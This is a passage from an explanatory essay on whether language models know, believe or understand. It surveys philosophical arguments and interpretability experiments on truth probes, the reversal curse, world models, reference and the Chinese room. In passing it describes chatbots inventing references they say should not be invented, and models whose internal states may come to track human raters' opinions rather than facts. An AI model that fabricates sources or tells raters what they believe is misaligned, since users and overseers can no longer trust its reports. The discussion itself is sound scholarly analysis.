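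This last point is true of some things but not others. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer model of someone adding 36 and 59 produces a real sum. Goddu and colleagues' argument works only if knowing is like the storm, which they assume in their comparison with maps without giving a reason. The abacus is also an odd comparison, because a person has to move every bead, while Claude computes a sum without anyone guiding the intermediate steps.

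Nor does serving someone else's purposes rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog still knows the way to the shops. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog also has purposes of its own, such as food and company, and that a language model has nothing comparable. This seems to be the real disagreement, and researchers are far apart on it:

- *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) concludes that even systems built to carry out tasks with a language model are not agents in the normal sense, because of defects that are intrinsic to them.
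- Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and infer the beliefs and desires that a thing must have to do this.
- Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence of internal representations but leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. They consider behaviour in games suggestive of planning, though not decisive.

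Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on the premise that ChatGPT answers questions. Goddu and colleagues would say that it doesn't do so in the sense that requires beliefs, any more than a ticket machine does. But we may not need to settle the dispute about agency to decide whether language models know things. If agency means having needs and a life of one's own, language models probably lack it, but it isn't obvious why knowing the capital of Texas should require it. If agency means choosing actions that lead to a goal, systems that spend hours finding and repairing a fault in a program have at least some of it.

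### Predicting a traffic light

In animal psychology, "instrumental" learning means learning what one's own actions bring about, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever produces food. Goddu and colleagues object that Yildirim and Paul use the word for nearly the opposite, a capacity to guess what comes next. They give the example of coloured lights on a wall that repeat green, yellow, red. Anyone can predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence.

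The distinction between predicting and intervening is sound, and a calculation makes it clear. Suppose there is a storm on 20% of days, and that a barometer's needle points low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of other days. Then

P(storm | needle is low) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69

P(storm | someone pushes the needle down) = 0.20

A complete record of barometer readings and weather shows how often storms follow a low reading. Without further assumptions, it can't show how often storms would follow if someone pushed the needle down. Pushing the needle has no effect on the weather, so storms would be as frequent as usual, but the same record would result if needles caused storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl concluded from arguments like this that a system which only fits observed data can never get beyond association.

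The transformer trained on orbits, which never learned the law of gravity, had only observations to learn from. A language model's training text also includes people's reports of what they did and what happened next. If someone writes that their son pushed the barometer needle down to "storm" before a picnic, the most accurate prediction of the next sentence depends on the probability of a storm when someone moves the needle, not the probability of a storm when the needle falls on its own. Next-token prediction therefore rewards knowledge of what interventions do wherever writers have described them.

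Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model receives its training data passively, but the data isn't purely observational. It includes scientific papers, for example, whose results are still experimental when someone else reads them.

Goddu and colleagues' own account of human learning is also consistent with this. They say people develop their concept of a cause from their own goal-directed actions and other people's, and an infant learns about other people's actions by watching.

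### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system that learned only by imitation could discover new causal facts, rather than just absorb ones that other people had discovered. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. The connections differed from world to world. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded what changed. It then used the results to choose the action that would raise a given variable as much as possible.

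The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions. In all the training worlds, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. They let the network act for itself in worlds where changing D was the best way to raise E. It ran the experiments, found the new connection, used it, and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had preceded the highest value or relying on correlations. A follow-up experiment confirmed that the network had to intervene in the new world, not just observe it, to succeed.

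A network can therefore learn from passive data how to find causes, though it has to act to find any new one. Much of its success came from the expert's demonstrations, which showed it a procedure guaranteed to reveal the connections. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered, and a cue indicated which. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination of variables.

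Written explanations helped determine what the networks learned, which is especially relevant to language models. Two networks could see the same objects and rewards but learn different lessons, depending on the explanations that came with them. In a separate task, the network earned a reward for picking an object that differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't indicate which property mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When the researchers later separated the three properties, those networks picked the object with the unusual shape.

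Lampinen and colleagues also tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had no post-training. The model had to discover which of the three properties earned a reward by changing objects and observing the results. The prompt contained four solved examples that involved only two of the properties. Chinchilla could solve new cases that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties, so the experiment is evidence of what a base model can do with a very good prompt, not of what it usually does.

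These results refute the claim that passive learning can never support causal reasoning, but they don't show that it is as good as acting. Lampinen and colleagues used artificial worlds with only a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and they expect models that also learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies. Many models now learn this way through reinforcement learning. A model that edits a program, runs it and sees the test fail gets the kind of evidence about "making" and "doing" that Goddu and colleagues say prediction lacks.

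In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) goes further and argues that pretraining itself resembles experiment. Under John Stuart Mill's method of difference, if two situations differ in only one circumstance and have different outcomes, that circumstance made the difference. Pietsch thinks language models apply this logic to words across an enormous variety of contexts. In a sentence about an ice cube, replacing "freezer" with "oven" changes what comes next, but replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" usually doesn't.

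This is a plausible account of how models learn which words matter, but a word that makes a difference to the text needn't stand for a cause. Mentioning an umbrella makes "rain" more likely, but umbrellas don't cause rain. Pietsch says the structure in the training text matches the world if the text is well chosen. His account depends mostly on that condition, because a model can distinguish umbrellas from causes of rain only if the text describes people opening umbrellas on dry days.

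### Building on what other people know

Even when the text contains causal knowledge, someone might object that a model has no evidence of its own. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that this objection would also rule out most human knowledge. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that evidence is knowledge used to reach further knowledge. A historian who knows the date of a treaty can use it to date a letter without having witnessed the signing. How the historian learned the treaty's date makes no difference. Gomes and Shyam compare this to a Markov process, in which the next step depends on the present state and not on the path that led to it.

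Writers have recorded a great deal of knowledge in text. According to one argument, a model that can learn some of this knowledge can use it as evidence to learn more, without seeing or touching anything.

This is a good reply to the demand for direct experience. Its weak point is the first step. Text also records mistakes, lies and fiction, so a sentence is evidence only to a reader who has some way of telling which sentences to trust. People check a source's reputation, compare accounts and notice contradictions. Pretraining doesn't reward truth as such, but it rewards a model for recognising what kind of text it is reading, because a physics textbook and a conspiracy forum continue differently. A model that can tell them apart has much of what it needs to tell reliable claims from unreliable ones, and post-training can then teach it to answer like the textbook.

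Gomes and Shyam also define knowledge as justified true belief, so their argument about evidence leaves them needing a case that models have beliefs.

### Acting on what it knows

Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge in his pragmatic sense but argues that they don't use it to guide their own conversation, which he calls a disconnect. For example, a chatbot may explain correctly why nobody should invent a reference and then invent one. He thinks the disconnect explains such fabrications and is particularly serious for ethical knowledge. He also thinks no amount of further training will remove it, because the core training method can't connect a chatbot's knowledge to its conversation.

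In his account, a chatbot's grammar, truthfulness, logic and ethics are all patterns in text, which the model learns from examples at different levels of abstraction. A model might therefore learn to state a rule without learning to follow it. Claude, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it does addition, and GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme correctly but failed to follow it.

But at least some of the facts a model can state do guide what it writes, so the claim that the connection is impossible is too strong. In the Dallas experiment, Claude's internal representation of the state determined which capital it named. Rules can also guide a model's output if it writes them down before applying them, though this doesn't always work. Researchers can measure how often the disconnect occurs and on which tasks.

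### Four standards for belief

The remaining condition is belief. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief to count as one. They meant a state that researchers could use a probe to read as the model's view of whether a sentence is true.

Accuracy requires the state to be right most of the time on subjects the model should do well on. Coherence requires the model's views to be consistent, so that if it treats a sentence as 90% likely to be true, it treats the negation as 10% likely. Uniformity requires the model to encode truth the same way across subjects, not with one code for cities and another for chemistry. Use requires the state to affect what the model does.

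Coherence has caused the most trouble, because truth probes can fall below chance on negated statements, as some did in the LLaMA experiment. A probe with no information would be right half the time, so a score below chance needs an explanation. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found one later in 2024, in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Truth changes a model's internal activity along two directions at once:

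change in activity ≈ τ·g + τ·p·s

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g has the same meaning for plain and negated statements, while s reverses for negated ones.

If a probe learns only from plain statements, it can't tell the two directions apart and learns their sum, g + s. On a true negated statement, the activity changes by g − s, and the probe's reading is

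(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

This is negative whenever s is the longer vector, so the probe labels true statements as false. Training on both kinds of sentence lets a probe isolate g, and a probe trained this way worked on both. The earlier failures therefore came largely from how researchers had trained the probes, and the models had a more coherent signal for truth than those probes suggested.

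There is also evidence of use. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that shifting a model's activity along a truth direction could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Uniformity is less certain, because researchers have mostly tested short, simple sentences about familiar facts. For such sentences, the truth is nearly always what most informed people would say, so a state that tracked informed opinion instead of truth would pass most of the same tests.

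Language models can also be incoherent about facts stored in their weights. In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could complete the sentence when it began with the name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

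Anyone who believed that Hawthorne composed the piece could answer both questions, so the failure seems to be strong evidence against the claim that the models believed it. But the cause appears to be narrower. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it doesn't train the model to produce A after B. Models can usually reverse the same sentence when it is in the prompt, so they have the necessary logic but can't always apply it to what they have memorised.

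Later work supports this explanation. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that training on text in both directions greatly reduced the problem. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that models often generalised better from facts in the prompt than from the same facts learned through further training. They narrowed the gap by also training models on inferences drawn from facts in the prompt.

People have one-way memories too. Few can immediately say which letter comes two before S, but they can work it out by reciting the alphabet forwards from M. A model that writes out its reasoning could similarly look for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother to check for a match.

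## Whether any of this is understanding

Understanding a subject seems to take more than knowing facts about it. A quiz contestant may know the melting point of tungsten without understanding metals. But people disagree about what else understanding requires, so two researchers can accept the same experimental results on a language model and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

The philosopher William James described a similar dispute in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James's friends couldn't agree whether the man had gone round the squirrel. James replied that the man had been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it, because it always faced him. After that, there was nothing left to find out. In 2011 David Chalmers turned this kind of answer into a test for verbal disputes.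 Both sides stop using the disputed word, and if they can't find anything else to disagree about, the dispute was only about the word. By this test, the argument over whether language models understand is only partly about the word "understand".

### Three grades of understanding

On one view, to understand something is to grasp how its parts, or the facts about it, hang together. Beckmann and Queloz adopt this view, which they find in several philosophers, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections". They distinguish three grades of it in language models:

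| Grade | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | different appearances of one thing, and the thing with what defines it | a description and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge; cats and mammals |
| State of the world | things that happen to go together | Marie Curie and physics |
| Principled | many facts, through one rule | all the sums on a clock, through adding angles |

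The evidence for conceptual understanding is good. Anthropic's researchers checked what Claude 3 Sonnet's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to, then forced that pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answered that it didn't have one, but with the pattern forced on, it said it was the bridge. Other researchers found a pattern for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in the face ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. So very different strings can lead to the same internal state, and for the bridge, that state clearly affects what the model writes.

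The Dallas experiment is evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, because Dallas being in Texas is a fact about the world and not part of what "Dallas" means. Principled understanding is harder to find in large models. The clearest example is still the small network that stopped relying on memorised clock sums and began adding angles. Claude's method for 36 + 59 shows a little principled understanding, since it uses the same last-digit feature for sums and journal references, but it has no single rule for numbers of any length.

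A sceptic could object that this sets too low a standard for understanding. A library catalogue connects "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" to one entry, and the entry determines which books the reader gets, but nobody thinks the catalogue understands American literature. However, the catalogue can't handle a request for "the man who wrote about Huck and Jim" unless a librarian has entered that phrase. Beckmann and Queloz tie understanding to coping with new circumstances, so they can treat the difference between the catalogue and a model as one of degree. Experiments can establish, one subject at a time, the range of cases in which a model's connections work, and the answer may differ between the mechanisms a model uses for the same task. But experiments can't settle whether connections that work in only a modest range of cases count as understanding.

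### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Some researchers treat a world model as what determines whether a system understands. Andrew Ng, for example, concluded from OthelloGPT that language models understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that this doesn't follow, because a system could track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and still lack what people mean by understanding. They don't deny that AI can understand.

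One of their examples is a computer made of dominoes, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along rows of dominoes, split, join and go round in loops. The layout of the rows makes the machine test whether a number is prime. To test 641, the operator stands 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first. A particular row falls if the machine finds a divisor, so it never falls for 641, which is prime.

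Someone with a perfect world model of the dominoes can correctly explain this by pointing out that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell, and neither did their neighbours. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is more satisfying and also makes prediction easier. Someone who knows what the machine does can predict at once that the row will fall for 645, which is divisible by 5, even on a machine with a completely different layout, while someone who only tracks dominoes has to follow the whole cascade again.

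Gupta and Pruthi take another example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people aren't satisfied with checking that every step of a proof is valid. They also want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier's one-sentence proof from 1990 is an extreme case. It establishes that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers for which

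x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). An ingenious rule always pairs off all but one of the triples, so their number is odd. Swapping y and z gives a different pairing. Because the number of triples is odd, at least one must be its own partner, which means y = z. For p = 13 that triple is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1² = 3² + 2².

Checking the full proof takes very little mathematics, but many mathematicians who can check it struggle to understand it. It's hard to see why anyone would think of its ingenious rule. Gupta and Pruthi borrow from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad a list of further abilities, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step is natural and outlining the strategy.

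A program that only checks proofs has none of these abilities. A model that finds a new proof must have more than a checker has, since it has to choose steps before there is a finished proof to check. To test for the rest, researchers could give a model a proof and ask it to outline the strategy or adapt the key step to a related theorem. The proof would have to be new, because a model could repeat published commentary on a well-known one.

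The last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. In 1913 Bohr proposed that electrons can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that an atom emits light when an electron jumps to a lower one:

energy of the light = energy of the outer orbit − energy of the inner orbit

Because electrons can occupy only certain orbits, atoms can emit only certain colours of light. Bohr needed this result to explain why heated elements emit light in sharp lines rather than a continuous spectrum. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that someone who can picture the jumping electrons but has never heard of the spectral lines doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem. By this standard, language models are better placed than the transformer trained on orbits, because their training text contains many accounts of why Bohr needed his theory.

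One could reply that a world model can include more than dominoes and electrons, so it could have a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the theory, and that putting understanding into the states assumes what the theory was meant to explain. This is a fair objection to a definition, but researchers can use probes and interventions to test whether a particular network has a state for primality, and whether changing that state changes the network's prediction about the row of dominoes. If they found such a state, whether to call it part of a world model would be a question of terminology.

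### An octopus on the telegraph line

A well-organised model might still produce words that aren't about anything. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means finding the intent behind it. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as getting someone to open a window, but training text contains only expressions.

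In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well. When she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

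This argument contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2 and got useless answers, but later models give sensible advice. These models have an advantage over the octopus because their training text includes a great deal about bears, which the islanders may never have mentioned. A person who knew only the islanders' messages would not know what to advise either. The later models' success doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because good advice could still consist of words that mean nothing to the adviser.

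Stevan Harnad had already raised this difficulty in 1990 and called it the grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would look up one string of characters and find only other strings, never the things they stand for. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the sceptical view its best-known name when they wrote that a language model stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

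Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that chatbots only manipulate linguistic form, and suggests why they seem to do more. In this account, people interpret a text by considering what the writer knows and believes, then working out what the writer must have wanted to convey, rather than by unpacking a meaning contained in the words. Readers do this by reflex, so they imagine a mind behind any fluent text. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this happen in the 1960s with his program that imitated a psychiatrist, when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

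This is a good reason to distrust the impression of talking to someone. But readers would have the same impression whether or not the model understood anything, so the explanation isn't evidence against understanding. Bender's claim that models manipulate only form is also ambiguous. If "form" means strings of characters, the Dallas experiment counts against the claim, because Claude's answer depended on an internal state for Texas, a name that wasn't in the prompt. If "form" covers everything a system can work out from strings, the claim is true by definition of any model trained on text, and no experiment could disprove it.

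Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained only on Java programs, without their inputs or outputs, and argued that it couldn't learn what the programs do. The blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, observes that modern models seem to have access to the meaning of Java. This might support the idea that meaning needs grounding, since developers now train models partly by running the code the models write. But segyges thinks defenders of the parrot argument face a dilemma. The 2021 paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. If the argument covers only such systems, it no longer applies to the leading models, which also learn from pictures and through reinforcement learning. If people apply it to those models anyway, they go beyond its premises.

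This reply works best for code, because running a program and receiving the result connects a model's symbols to what the computer does. The model has no connection as direct as that between the word "grief" and the emotion.

### Borrowed reference

Philosophers have proposed other ways for words to refer to things. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a name refers to depends on the name's history. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman when they use his name. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. As Millière and Buckner recount, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. If a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, its words could refer to things it has never encountered.

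Kripke added the condition that a speaker must intend to use a name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention, so their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. It is unclear whether language models can have such intentions, and Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because it ensures that the model continues earlier usage. Jessica Pepp drops the condition and allows mechanical repetition to pass reference on.

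Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald also think that models inherit meaning from the people who wrote the training text, but they noticed that this can't explain the meaning of names that models sometimes introduce for new things. For example, a model might draw a picture with keyboard characters and then name its parts, which nobody in the training text had named. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intentions, if crediting it with them best explains what it does.

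Even if a model's words can borrow their reference from human usage, this shows only that its output is meaningful, not that the model understands it. A photocopy of a letter about Texas is also about Texas, though the photocopier understands nothing. Whether the argument works also depends far more on which theory of reference is right than on anything researchers could find inside a model.

### Meaning from use and from training

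Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill doubt that reference is so important. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither refers to a clear thing in the world. In Millière and Buckner's account, Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. For instance, anyone who understands "taller" will infer from "Ann is taller than Bo" that Bo is shorter than Ann. People use concepts whenever they write, so text contains plenty of evidence about these roles, and a model could learn them from text alone.

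This view is closer to what people usually mean by understanding, and part of it is testable. Researchers can check which inferences a model draws and whether they depend on the right internal states, as they did with Claude's features for smallness and opposites. But roles alone may not determine what a concept is about. The single bit that tracked a ball between two boxes could equally have represented whether a lamp was on or off. A large vocabulary leaves much less room for such reinterpretation, because each word must fit with thousands of others. Ned Block, who helped develop this theory of meaning, also required the network of concepts to connect sensory inputs to behaviour, and a model trained on text has no obvious equivalent. Millière and Buckner add that it's unclear whether statistical associations between words amount to inferences or only simulate them.

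Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that post-training could give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, because it rewards accurate answers. Suppose the islander sent the octopus a special signal whenever its advice on building a catapult worked. The octopus would then learn which advice works, as well as what people write about catapults. On this view, a model could represent the world without a camera or a body, and adding a camera wouldn't be enough if the model learned only to predict the next picture.

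The argument is weakest when people judge accuracy. Human raters reward answers they believe, so a model's internal states might acquire the function of tracking the raters' opinions rather than the facts. This problem doesn't arise when the reward depends on whether a program runs. The argument is therefore stronger for programming than for history, and stronger for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning on checkable problems than for models trained only on ratings. Researchers could look for this difference by testing a model before and after each kind of training, using cases where the usual opinion is wrong.

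### The Chinese room

A critic can accept every one of these links and still deny that there is anyone who understands. John Searle gave the classic argument in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People push questions in Chinese under the door. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and pushes out other characters, which are excellent answers. He still doesn't understand Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, Searle concluded that no computer could understand Chinese just by running a program.

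The rule book could contain all the weights of a language model instead of a table of stored replies, and Searle could do the multiplications on paper. If a researcher found a representation of Texas in those calculations, Searle wouldn't change his mind, because he would regard it as more symbols.

The usual answer, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, much as a neuron is one part of a brain. He may not understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rule book and the paper, might. Searle responded that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply think his head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's ignorance is no evidence about whether the other one understands. He could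 answer questions about a story perfectly in Chinese, yet have no idea what happened in it if someone asked him in English.

Searle's story is also much harder to imagine than it seems. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take a man about 500 years at one per second. This doesn't refute Searle, because slowness doesn't change what a program computes, but people's intuitions about a man with a rule book are a poor guide to a process of that size. The systems reply also has limits, since it shows only that the whole system could understand even though the man doesn't.

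Searle's argument gets much of its force from the experience of understanding a language, which people notice when an announcement at a foreign airport switches to a language they know. If "understanding" includes that experience, then whether a language model understands depends on whether it is conscious. That question is about more than the meaning of a word, but probes and interventions weren't designed to answer it, and researchers haven't agreed on a test that would.

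Murray Shanahan made a less sweeping case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human-written text. The model completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong in the same way as one about Frodo returning to the Shire. In his view, something has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately in response to evidence from that world.

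Shanahan was writing about the model on its own, and allowed that such words fit better when a larger system can consult the world, particularly through a robot's body. Systems can therefore meet his requirement to different degrees. An agent that predicts that a program will work, runs it, finds an error and changes its approach is responding to evidence, and researchers can measure how well it does so. But they can't measure whether files and error messages are enough of a shared world, or whether it has to include cups, doors and other people. The answer depends on how broadly to apply words that people developed to describe creatures with bodies.

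### Understanding as the best interpretation

People can't observe each other's understanding directly either. In 2023 Bram van Dijk, Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues argued that people attribute understanding to one another because it helps them predict what someone will do without considering the complicated workings of that person's brain. They proposed attributing understanding to language models when doing so is useful in the same way. A programmer who assumes that an assistant understands what a variable is for can often predict how it will edit the code, but couldn't do so by thinking about its billions of weights.

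But such attributions can be useful even when nobody believes them. A chess player may find it helpful to think that a program wants to protect its queen. Treating Block's lookup machine as intelligent would be just as useful, so anyone who agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent can't accept that usefulness alone makes an attribution true.

Cappelen and Dever infer that ChatGPT has beliefs from the observation that it answers questions. According to Millière and Buckner, this inference relies on holism about the mind, here the view that nothing can answer a question without beliefs and intentions that make its answer a coherent act. But on that view, good evidence that ChatGPT has no stable beliefs would also be a reason to doubt that it had been answering questions.

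There is some evidence of this kind. Millière and Buckner report that models' answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and that models which solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the old question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise a related problem about degrees of belief. A researcher might ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of each answer as the model's confidence in it. But that share depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less random. At temperature T, the probability of answer i becomes

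pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model has only two answers to a question about the capital of Texas, with probabilities of 0.8 for "Austin" and 0.2 for "Houston" at a temperature of 1:

| Temperature | Share of "Austin" answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |

The user chooses the temperature, and a belief about the capital of Texas shouldn't depend on it. A researcher could use the probabilities at a temperature of 1, but these are probabilities of tokens, not facts. A low probability for "Austin" might only mean the model was likely to begin its answer with "The capital is".

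People are inconsistent too. Their survey answers change with the wording of a question, but we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Researchers can make a more useful comparison by measuring how much of what a model says stays the same when someone rephrases the question, asks in another language or insists on a wrong answer, and whether the model acts on what it says. These results matter a great deal on an interpretive view, because whether a model understands depends on the overall pattern of its behaviour. GPT-4's answers about balancing changed when balls and boxes became spheres and cubes, which is a reason not to interpret it as understanding balance, though it may have understood other things. No measurement can determine exactly how consistent a model or a person has to be to count as understanding.

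Chalmers suggests that researchers can make progress without settling whether models understand. In the programme that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers would look inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but needn't have every feature of human ones. For example, a state might guide everything a model writes about a user's plans and change when the user corrects it, yet disappear when the conversation ends.
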